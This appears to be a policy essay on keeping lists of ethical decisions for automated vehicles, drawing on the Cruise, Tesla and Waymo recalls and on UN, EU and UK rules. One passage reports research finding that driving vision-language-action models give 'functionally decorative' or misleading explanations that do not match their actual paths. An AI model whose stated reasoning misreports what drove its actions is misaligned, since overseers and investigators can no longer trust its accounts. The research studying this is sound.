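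The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 was carrying out a collision response its designers had planned. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one part of the software detected collisions and selected a response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A human driver would usually get out and look before moving the car.

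In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses investigators' reports to reconstruct a robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. The software had classed the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then. Her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

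Cruise's report presents this as a good rule that the software applied badly because it misread the collision. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. Koopman thinks the design was also at fault. The software had recent evidence that the taxi had probably struck a pedestrian, so he thinks the taxi should have needed at least a remote worker's approval before moving again.

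Koopman has the stronger case. The rule relied on a correct diagnosis immediately after a crash, when the car itself may hide a person close to the bumper from its sensors. Cruise had listed the decision but chosen a bad rule for it, and the misreading exposed the mistake. The list also had a gap. The taxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but nothing in its software dealt adequately with a person who disappears from tracking after another car hits her. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking her through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

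Cruise later estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its 950 vehicles had each driven 100 miles a day, that would have meant between three or four such collisions a year and one every three years. The company updated the software so that a taxi in the same situation would stay still.

After a Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a human remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the taxi directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The child reported minor injuries.

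### A stop sign and seven conditions

In October 2020, Tesla deliberately gave some early users of "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", a Level 2 system, a rolling-stop function. It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, without halting.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla lists seven conditions for its cars to roll through a stop sign without fully stopping. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility. The system had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

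Tesla had evidently considered blind corners and fast roads. With a half-second reaction time and firm braking, a car travelling at 5.6 mph can stop in less than two metres. Tesla knew of no crashes connected with the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

But the conditions required only that the car *detect* nobody, and a full stop gives the system and the driver more time to notice someone they have missed. A blind person waiting at the kerb may also rely on hearing cars stop, and cannot know which drivers have changed the setting. Drivers who roll through a stop sign usually decide to do so at one junction, after looking, but the setting let a Tesla owner decide once, from a menu, for every junction that met the conditions.

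Tesla had therefore listed the decision but, at least by the regulator's standard, made it badly. A longer list would not have prevented this, because the decision was already written down. The function had been in use for 15 months when Tesla discussed it with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided to disable it in 53,822 vehicles. When Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles a year later, Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions still included failing to come to a complete stop.

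### When two good rules meet at a school bus

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's taxis stopped or slowed for these buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some drove on too soon.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had features to keep the taxis out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until an August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could determine that a taxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and move the taxi forward to clear the road.

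| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo produces the release with the new prediction method, which reaches much of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a taxi slows to 5 mph and passes a bus whose stop arm is still out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all the affected taxis |
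| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A taxi in Austin passes a bus after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another taxi passes a bus in Austin while children are boarding |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces a review of whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo had listed both decisions, and each answer was reasonable by itself. But it had not adequately settled which should prevail when they conflicted, and the combination became dangerous without anyone changing either rule. Such omissions make a list hard to complete, because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of entries. A list of 155 entries contains 11,935 pairs. Most of them will never matter, but someone has to work out which ones do, and do it again when the software changes.

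The fix gave priority to staying stopped for the bus. The January failure was different because a person badly carried out part of a sound rule. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows that the taxi stayed stopped until the remote assistant made a mistake. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported the March case, in which children were again boarding.

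According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a citation depends on somebody recording the taxi.

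Waymo had a similar difficulty with roadworks. In May 2026 seven of its taxis drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo changed the priorities, improved its recognition of roadworks and returned to freeways in late June. Rivers reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California then banned Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways.

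### Choices that nobody wrote down

Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to features that people had designed and could describe. Faults are harder to trace in an end-to-end system, in which one network learns to turn camera images and basic information, such as speed, into a path. In a conventional system, separate programs recognise a cyclist, predict her movement and plan a path, so engineers can test what passes between them. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that end-to-end systems lack the clear interfaces that let engineers test each module.

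Suppose a team trains such a network to match the paths of recorded drivers as closely as possible. In one type of scene, half the drivers pass a cyclist at 0.8 metres and half at 1.6. If the training penalises the square of the error and the network can give only one answer, the answer with the smallest penalty is the average, 1.2 metres, which no driver chose and no engineer specified.

Some newer systems generate or store many possible paths and pick the one with the best score. Motzkus and Bernhard describe scores that combine similarity to human driving with progress and penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area and running traffic lights. Engineers write those penalties, so part of the decision becomes visible again. But a car avoids the collision penalty whether it passes a cyclist at 40 centimetres or at 1.5 metres. Unless the score includes passing distance, the recorded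 human driving largely determines how much room the cyclist gets.

Recordings can teach a network other bad habits besides squeezing past cyclists. When the Waymo taxi passed the school bus in January, five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. A network trained on recordings from that street without correction would have been trained on several examples of vehicles ignoring a stop arm.

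For a learned system, the entry for passing distance should therefore record the driving data, the people who selected it, the scoring rule, and the distances the finished vehicle leaves in tests. The test measurements are needed because the team can't tell from the training records alone how much room the vehicle will leave.

### Recovering a choice after training

The most direct way to get those measurements is to put a cyclist in front of the vehicle, in simulation or on a track, and vary the road width, her speed, the oncoming traffic and the light. Testers can measure the passing distance this way without knowing how the network works. But they can't cover every situation, because ten features with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations, and retraining the network can change any of the results. They also have to think of the features that matter. If nobody tries a cargo bike,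 the tests won't show that the vehicle passes cargo bikes too closely.

Motzkus and Bernhard look inside the network instead. They take the internal numbers the network uses to score each path and train a second, smaller network to rewrite them as a longer set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They can often interpret a feature by collecting the scenes that activate it most strongly. They then suppress a feature associated with bad driving and see how the choice of path changes. This improved collision avoidance, compliance with traffic lights and staying within the drivable area, without retraining the driving model.

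This is good evidence that the features influence the driving and don't just correlate with it. Its use for an ethical list is more limited, because someone must already have a standard for judging a feature bad. The benchmark scores supplied that standard for collisions and red lights, but they would not supply one for how uneasy a cyclist feels.

Other researchers hope that a vehicle's software can produce explanations of its decisions. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text, and can produce a written explanation along with a path. An explanation such as "slowing because a child may be behind the van" would make it much easier to list ethical considerations, but it may have nothing to do with why the vehicle slows. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the model uses it to produce the action, rather than producing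 the two in parallel.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests this by replacing two driving models' explanations with written reasons for braking hard, turning or accelerating in the same scene. As long as a model still had the camera images or the car's recent motion, its path barely changed. The paper calls the explanations "functionally decorative". They had no measurable influence on one model, and a small influence on the other only after the researchers removed the images.

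*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a related failure after adding a small sideways offset to the text supplied to the model. The planned path became badly wrong, but the model's stated reasoning, to keep accelerating and steer slightly, stayed correct, so an investigator who read only the explanation would have missed the error. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that a safe path can also come with a misleading explanation. It adds that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so some designs move the reasoning into the network's hidden states, where it is harder to check.

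These results concern particular models. Later models may connect their stated reasoning and actions more closely, which researchers can test. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object that the model's reasoning singled out and measures whether its reasoning and path change in response. A company should run this kind of test before it records a model's explanation as the reason for a decision.

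The remaining approach is to add values after training. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) attaches a component that learns from human feedback. One version learns to minimise casualties, and another learns to follow Kant's ban on using people merely as means. The component deals with forced choices just before a collision, so the training data still determine the everyday passing distance.

A simpler addition would reject any path that comes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. This puts back into the system a written decision that people can read and argue about. It also requires the software to identify the cyclist and measure the gap reliably, which is the kind of separate step that end-to-end designs remove. If every path breaks the rule, the software needs another rule for what to do next. Added rules can conflict with each other, as Waymo's did, so they need the same testing as the rest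 of the system.

### Keeping an incomplete list useful

The three cases support the doubt that a list can be complete, but listing is still useful. Cruise and Tesla had each made an identifiable decision that an outsider could have challenged before anyone was hurt or any car rolled through a junction. Waymo could fix its conflict quickly because its engineers knew which features were involved. A list also needs some provision for the decisions it misses.

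One provision is a way for people outside the company to add entries. Waymo's own monitoring identified the first school-bus case, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that media reports prompted the official investigation, and Austin's school district documented the violations there. A school bus driver who sees an automated taxi drive improperly should be able to get the question added to the list without press coverage. Each new entry should also include a list of the existing entries it could conflict with.

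The list also needs triggers that force a review. One is a rise in the rate of a particular event, which led Waymo's engineers to the fault in October. The company decided on a fix 38 days after the first known case and finished installing it 18 days after that. A software release should also trigger a review, even if it does not change the rule in question. If reviewers had asked which behaviours depended on the prediction method, someone might have tested the August release beside a waiting school bus. Entering a new city, changing the training data and receiving a traffic citation are also good reasons for a review.

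Finally, the vehicle needs a default for situations that nobody listed. This is difficult because the software may not recognize them as such. Cruise's software treated the crash as a side impact, for which it had a response ready, so a default reserved for unclassified crashes would not have helped. But when the trapped pedestrian caused one of the taxi's front wheels to slip, the software switched to a restricted mode and stopped the car without identifying the cause. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A default should therefore respond to simple signs of trouble, such as unexplained contact, a slipping wheel or a person who vanishes from tracking.

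How a vehicle should respond after hitting a pedestrian depends on where it is. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving. That makes sense on most city streets, but much less sense in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of a fire station.

A company can also keep its vehicles away from situations it has not yet decided how to handle. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi detected potentially impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted service the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, while it developed a permanent remedy. In November it stopped using freeways nationwide. Such restrictions lengthen passengers' journeys, and some passengers may lose a trip they depended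 on, so the company should record these effects and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

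## The case for the manufacturer keeping the list

A date for reviewing a flood restriction is useful only if somebody with the authority to lift the restriction remembers it. Somebody also has to add questions from bus drivers and schools to the list, and reopen old entries when the software changes. One view is that the manufacturer should do this, meaning the company that develops the automated driving system (ADS) and answers to regulators for it. For a robotaxi, that is often the software developer rather than the carmaker.

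One small driving decision is how much room an automated taxi leaves when it passes a cyclist. A cyclist with a camera could measure the gap, but only the developer can look up whether it comes from a written rule, a penalty in a scoring formula or the habits of the drivers in the training data. The developer also receives data from the fleet every day and can change the gap in every taxi with one update. An outside committee that met four times a year might review a distance that engineers had already changed.

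The developer's engineers also make many choices about sensors, data and margins before any outsider has a vehicle to examine, so the developer can record the reasons at the time. These records are usually more reliable than reasons reconstructed after a crash. If another body kept the list, engineers might come to see the ethical questions as that body's job.

### How ISO 39003 divides the work

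ISO's ethics standard covers what a vehicle's designer or manufacturer should consider. Its clause on governance, assessment and evaluation has separate headings for the higher organisational level, the development organisational level, and specific development and implementation processes. It also has a heading for checking against ethical criteria after implementation. A later clause covers review and re-evaluation after updates to the control system.

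In a taxi company, the directors might decide that nobody may trade cyclists' safety for shorter journeys, and give someone the budget and authority to enforce this. Development managers would then set a minimum distance between taxis and cyclists and say who may change it, and engineers would test each version of the software against that distance. After release, somebody would check whether the distances the taxis leave serve the purpose for which the minimum was chosen. This is different from checking that the software meets its specification, because a taxi could leave exactly the specified 1.5 metres and still frighten cyclists on a windy bridge.

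A company can have reason to look again even without an update. Moving to a new city, for example, need not change the control system, so the company would have to catch any new problem there through its checks after release. The standard is only guidance and sets no penalty for a company that neglects this work.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Manufacturers will have binding duties, though mainly about safety, under the same two UN texts that set requirements for fallback users. The vehicle-standards forum adopted both texts on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The texts have closely matching technical content but belong to different treaties (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

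| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 (draft number) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China | 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea |
| Effect | Optional for each country | Binding on the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals |
| Who reviews the safety case | Depends on the country, which may designate an assessor | The authority that approves vehicle types |
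| Position in December 2026 | Adopted, with national decisions to follow | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 |

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into American law. The regulation may still influence what American regulators accept as good evidence of safety.

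Both instruments give the manufacturer three continuing jobs. One is to run a safety management system, the processes and assigned roles a company uses to control safety. Sidley describes the system as covering development, production, deployment and the period afterwards, with regular independent audits by people inside and outside the company. An auditor could ask who has permission to change the distance a vehicle leaves when passing cyclists, then check whether that person approved the last change.

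The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer might claim, for example, that the taxi passes cyclists without exposing them to unreasonable risk. The argument could be that a 1.5-metre gap leaves room for a cyclist to swerve round a pothole, and the evidence could include track tests and measurements of how far cyclists swerve. If those measurements later turn out to be too low, the claim fails even though the taxi is behaving as designed.

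Finally, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its account of the hazards. UNECE's draft guidance, *ADS* (2026), provides reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences but adds no obligations.

The rules rely heavily on the company's own records. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules depend more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. This supports having the manufacturer keep the list, since it will need staff, files and audits for its safety record anyway. Adding ethical questions to that record would cost much less than creating a second one elsewhere.

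### Do these duties cover ethics?

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says the draft global regulation covers driving performance, safe interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. Neither the notice nor Sidley's longer account lists ethical considerations as a separate item. The UN duties therefore seem to cover an ethical question only when it affects safety. Passing distance affects safety, but having a fleet wait under bedroom windows at two in the morning may not.

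Even on safety, the manufacturer has to make value judgements. Under the UN rules, an ADS should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A guidance proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. One company might decide that a careful driver leaves a cyclist one metre of space, and another might decide on two. Each would have to explain its choice to the authority, but might not have to consult cyclists.

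European law is more explicit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and it contains several ethical requirements:

- The system must keep appropriate distances from other road users and give the highest priority to protecting human life.
- If it can't avoid a risk to one life or another, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.
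- It must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of people outside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

The same regulation requires a safety management system that covers "safety and continued compliance" over the whole life cycle, which it defines as design to decommissioning. Together, these provisions mean that a manufacturer must keep meeting the ethical requirements after every update. The manufacturer therefore has a legal duty to keep some ethical considerations current, but only the few that the Commission wrote into the requirements. It does not have to look for others or record whom it consulted. The assessors who check its work must be competent in functional safety and able to make the link with cybersecurity, but the regulation does not require them to know anything about ethics.

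The European Commission suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 taxis, each running 12 hours a day, would have just under one death a year. A fleet could meet this target while unfairly protecting passengers well and cyclists badly. But the manufacturer also has to show that the system does not raise the risk compared with manual driving in each relevant traffic scenario. If the manufacturer treats overtaking a bicycle as a separate scenario, fewer crashes between cars can't make up for more crashes when overtaking bicycles.

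*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March without changing the ethical requirements. It added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how small a child the car should be able to detect. The authority tests the car with an object of the declared size, but the annex sets no minimum size and does not require the manufacturer to justify its choice.

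### One entry from concept to withdrawal

The history of a single entry shows how a manufacturer might keep the list. The company, its figures and its job titles are invented.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens to the entry on passing cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Product safety lead | Sets a minimum gap of 1.5 metres after talking to cyclists, and records that passengers will sometimes have to wait |
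| Training | Data lead | Finds that recorded drivers leave 1.2 metres on average, removes the closest passes and adds the gap to the scoring rule |
| Release | Safety case owner | Reviews the tests, accepts no more than one pass in 1,000 below the minimum, and signs |
| Near miss | Fleet monitoring analyst | Finds that a taxi passed 60 centimetres from a cyclist who had steered round a pothole, and reopens the entry |
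| Update | Software change manager | Makes taxis wait where the road surface could push a cyclist outwards, and tests the new rule against the existing ones |
| Withdrawal | End-of-service manager | Confirms that no vehicle still uses the system, then archives the figure, the reasons and the measurements |

The table assigns each stage to a job rather than a named person, so that someone still has the duty after a resignation. It also shows why the reasons for a number have to be passed on with it. If the data lead knew only that the minimum was 1.5 metres, she might have tested it on smooth roads, but knowing that the figure allowed for swerving would have given her a reason to look for potholes.

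The near miss is the stage most likely to go unrecorded, because the cyclist was unhurt and may not have complained. European rules require the ADS to log events such as detected collisions and the start of emergency manoeuvres. It has to log a deliberate crossing of a lane marking only if the crossing comes in the 30 seconds before certain other events, including a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. A taxi that crossed the line, passed too close and drove on without braking hard might therefore leave nothing about the pass in the mandatory log. The company would find the near miss only by collecting more data than the law requires.

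The European Commission wants to tighten this part of the UN rules. Its October paper for the working group, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, proposes explicitly linking findings from vehicles in service to corrective action and a review of the approval. In the example, the 60-centimetre pass could then lead to both a new rule and a review of the claim that cyclists face no unreasonable risk.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must keep its confidential analysis for ten years after it stops producing the vehicle type. If the last taxi leaves the factory in 2030 and is withdrawn from service in 2042, the company could lawfully discard the analysis in 2040, while the taxi is still in use. The manufacturer should keep the entry for at least as long as the vehicles are in service, and longer if an injured cyclist could still bring a claim.

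### Warning signs and the Molly problem

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to connect the safety case to what happens on the road. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the fleet crosses the threshold, the company has to ask whether the claim is still true. "No more than one pass in 1,000 closer than 1.5 metres" would work as an indicator for the cyclist entry.

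Another European Commission paper from October, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour. Leading indicators give the manufacturer's daily data much of its value. If 2,000 taxis each passed ten cyclists a day, and one pass in 1,000 was too close, the company would count about 140 close passes a week. If an update raised the rate by half, the count would rise to about 210, far more than chance would explain. If the same fleet hit about seven cyclists a year, a similar rise would add only three or four collisions a year, and it could take several years to distinguish that from chance.

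An indicator can include only what the vehicle detects and records. The *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, examines this limit through the "Molly problem". A self-driving vehicle with nobody aboard hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The problem is to decide what the vehicle should do next and what it should have recorded.

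Researchers surveyed the public about three things that an international road-traffic convention leads people to expect of human drivers: stopping at the scene, calling the police and helping to establish what happened. For a vehicle, the third means recording the accident. Large majorities thought that automated vehicles should do all three, and also believed that they would. People judged a crash more harshly if the vehicle lacked these abilities, even when this made no difference to the victim.

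Respondents were more willing to say they preferred vehicles with the equipment than to pay for it. The ITU takes this as a sign that the market alone may not provide what people want. It warns that the interests of pedestrians and cyclists could be completely neglected if manufacturers alone choose the equipment. This is evidence against leaving everything to the manufacturer, but it is more about what companies install than about who should write up their decisions.

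The survey also matters for how a vehicle drives before a crash. If a vehicle might fail to notice that it has hit someone, the ITU argues, its software should penalise manoeuvres that make an undetected collision more likely. This would favour giving a cyclist extra room on whichever side a taxi's sensors are weakest. The European log should be treated with the same caution, because it covers only collisions that the system detects. If the software mistakes the impact with Molly for a bump in the road, the log may not record a collision.

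Good recordings would still answer only some of her parents' questions. They could show that the vehicle passed 80 centimetres from the kerb at 25 mph, but not why the company thought that was enough room. In a similar example from the ITU, a vehicle has to pass between a parked car and a pedestrian. It should leave more room on the pedestrian's side, and after a crash the developer would need to show how it had decided on that behaviour. The developer would find the answer in a list of ethical considerations.

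### Can a company be trusted with its own list?

A manufacturer has a commercial interest in the answers. A narrower gap makes trips faster, and the person who keeps the list may report to a manager whose targets include journey times. Supporters reply that wrong answers also hurt the manufacturer. In the EU, its safety-management certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the manufacturer at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failures that the manufacturer does not address immediately.

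This reply is convincing for injuries but much less so for milder harms. A cyclist who gives up riding to work because the taxis frighten her costs the company nothing. Her objection is more likely to be kept if whoever keeps the list reports directly to the board and must record both outside objections and the company's answers to them.

Fear of liability can also discourage honest records. If an engineer writes "we accept about 20 close passes a day", an injured cyclist's lawyer can use that record against the company, so the company's own lawyers may prefer something vaguer. A legal duty to keep specific entries would reduce that temptation, because omitting one would itself be a breach.

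Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. The EU regulation lets a manufacturer keep its detailed hazard analysis on its own premises, where inspectors can see it but the public can't. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since rivals could copy a training method. But passing distance is hard to justify as a trade secret, because any cyclist can measure it. A company could publish the minimum gap, the reasons for it and the measured results, and still keep its code secret.

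### When people leave or the company fails

Staff turnover weakens the claim that the developer knows why its vehicles behave as they do. If 15% of a team leaves each year, only about a fifth of the people who made a decision will still be there after ten years. The company then depends on what the others wrote down. A good record, such as the value register in IEEE 7000, would let a newcomer trace a requirement to the value behind it. It should also list the options the team rejected, or the newcomer may reintroduce one of them. Renewing the EU certificate every three years helps a little, because someone must explain the company's processes to an auditor again.

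Insolvency is a more serious problem. Under the EU regulation, the approval authority keeps the formal package of documents for at least ten years after production ends, but the manufacturer keeps the confidential analysis of hazards. If the company collapses, the authority would still have a description of what the system does but might lose much of the reasoning behind it. The taxis could also remain in service with no one left who is able to update them.

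The simplest remedy is for the manufacturer to deposit a sealed copy of the list and the analysis with the authority or another custodian, who would open it if the company failed. That would preserve the record but not the ability to act on it, unless a new owner took over the software. If no one did, the vehicles should stop driving themselves. The regulation already allows for this, because the expiry of a manufacturer's certificate can lead to the withdrawal of the vehicle's approval.

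### When suppliers hold the knowledge

A car manufacturer may have bought the driving system from another company. In March, the European Commission amended the EU rules to try to deal with this. Manufacturers previously had to make suitable arrangements with their suppliers to ensure that the suppliers' safety management met most of the same requirements as their own. The amendment extended this duty to cover any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the system, including service providers and the manufacturer's own sub-organisations. For valet parking, the manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance, whoever else takes part.

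A contract can require a supplier to answer questions, but the carmaker has to know what to ask. In the UN working group, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have raised the alternative of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. In their paper, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they expect this to allow independent audits and avoid repeating the same assessment for different vehicles. They also warn that suppliers might withhold information, some requirements would be hard to divide, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

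Each entry on the list should probably belong to whoever can change the behaviour it describes. A supplier that sells the same system to five carmakers should keep the entry on passing cyclists, and each carmaker should keep the entries on where it mounts the sensors. Taxi operators would keep those on where vehicles wait and how many remote assistants are on duty. The European Commission's October proposals include a similar split, with operators responsible for operation and manufacturers for design. Someone would still have to handle questions that involve more than one party, such as whether a sensor position that suits the carmaker's styling leaves the supplier's software unable to detect a child.

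End-to-end systems cast doubt on the premise of the manufacturer's case, that the developer knows what its vehicles decide. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need their own requirements. Its paper cites their opacity and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. The developer of such a system may not know why a taxi left a cyclist 60 centimetres of space. But it has the model, the training data and the means to run the same scene a thousand times with small changes, so it is better placed than anyone else to find out. An outsider who doubted the result would need the developer's permission to repeat the test.

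## The case for a public authority or independent committee keeping the list

The strongest argument for having a public authority or an independent committee keep the list of ethical considerations is that a taxi company's decisions can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The passenger accepted the company's terms and the investors accepted the chance of losing money, but the cyclist whom the taxi passed at 60 centimetres had agreed to nothing. If the company narrows the gap to shorten its trips, it puts her at more risk for its customers' benefit. The company's engineers may know exactly how dangerous a narrower gap is, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger she should accept, just as factory owners' knowledge of their own chimneys doesn't entitle them to set the legal limit on smoke.

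She can't easily opt out either. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, raised this problem of consent in the 2022 UK Government paper on self-driving vehicles. It also warned that some groups could be no safer, or face new hazards, even if total casualties fell sharply. Since 2000, American roads have on average become safer for drivers and more dangerous for pedestrians. Carmakers compete on safety ratings, but the CDEI said this had often helped the people inside cars more than the people outside.

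If companies decide separately, road users also can't count on automated vehicles to behave consistently. If one firm's taxis leave a cyclist one metre when passing and another's leave two, she has to guess how much room the taxi behind her will leave. Only a body with authority over both firms can set a common minimum.

### What Britain's advisers proposed

The CDEI interviewed 32 experts and proposed that the developer write down how its vehicle should behave, regulators approve the result, and a committee advise the regulators.

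The developer's document, a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept", was to set constraints on the vehicle's behaviour and rank them for when they conflict. The CDEI thought road rules were not enough because phrases such as "when it is safe to do so" leave the ethical judgement to a driver. Its eight sample constraints require a vehicle to avoid collisions, keep a safe distance, stay on the road, and avoid movements that hurt passengers or make them uncomfortable. The vehicle should, however, leave the road if that lowers the overall risk. It should also avoid forcing other vehicles to break the constraints, avoid alarming people, and follow directions from authorised people such as police officers.

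Suppose a police officer waves a self-driving taxi forward, close to a nervous pedestrian. In the CDEI's example, following an officer's directions ranks above not alarming people, so the taxi goes. Staying on the road ranks higher still, so the taxi would not follow the officer's directions over the pavement to get round a crash unless leaving the road would lower the overall risk. A police force might well object to that ranking, and could do so before any taxi blocked a rescue, because the ranking would be written down.

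Eight constraints make 28 pairs, and the examples rank only six of those pairs. For instance, they don't rank passengers' comfort against alarming people outside, although a taxi that brakes early and hard to reassure a pedestrian makes its passengers less comfortable. The CDEI meant the examples as illustrations and left each developer to complete its own set, within some limits. A concept must not unfairly discriminate between road users, cause people nearby unjustified concern for their safety, or require other road users to break the rules. A developer also could not make cyclists or pedestrians carry a device so that its vehicles could detect them.

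The CDEI was less clear about publication. In one recommendation it called for the whole concept to be made public once regulators had authorised the vehicle, but in another it called only for a summary. A summary could say that the company "prioritises vulnerable road users" and leave out the ranking that shows whether it does.

### A committee that could only advise

The Committee on AV Ethics and Safety would have included experts in fields such as engineering, human factors and ethics; a member with expertise in disability; and lay members, who might include pedestrians or cyclists. A subcommittee representing different road users would have advised on road rules. In its work on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission had already discussed a forum for adapting those rules.

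The CDEI wanted the committee to give only "contestable advice". It could assess whether regulators had struck the right balance in authorising a vehicle, but could not overrule the transport secretary. Its reports and minutes would be public by default. The CDEI modelled it on the Food Standards Agency's scientific committees, including the one that advises on novel foods.

The table shows how the CDEI divided the duties over a vehicle's life. The committee's role was to advise the Department for Transport at each stage.

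| Stage | Developer | Regulators | Subject of the committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Tests the vehicle with a safety driver and writes the safety case | Review the safety case and audit the company's safety management | Guidance for companies seeking authorisation |
| Authorisation | Publishes a summary of the approved safety case | Assess collision risks, road rules, equality and privacy | How to interpret the rules |
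| Operator licensing | Gives safety information to the taxi operator, which writes its own safety case | Check that the operator's service suits the area, especially its remote operation | How to interpret the rules |
| Monitoring | Reports incidents and overall results on safety, fairness and privacy | Look for patterns and add new kinds of reportable incident | Whether policy needs revising |
| Response | Makes the required changes and resubmits the safety case | Order changes, impose penalties or withdraw authorisation | Whether policy needs revising |

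This arrangement would have given an outsider several chances to question an entry. A cyclists' group could have objected to the published summary, taken its objection to the committee and later asked the regulator for data on close passes.

It is unclear whether ministers set up the committee. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles published in June, covers the kind of question the committee would have advised on but gives the committee no role. Because the CDEI had recommended a non-statutory committee, ministers could create it without new legislation, but they could also quietly decide not to.

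### The Automated Vehicles Act and its ten principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives most of the power to the transport secretary. A vehicle first needs the same technical approval as any new model. The transport secretary can then authorise it if it passes the "self-driving test", which requires a feature that is designed to let the vehicle travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. After that, regulators monitor the vehicle and enforce the rules, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents.

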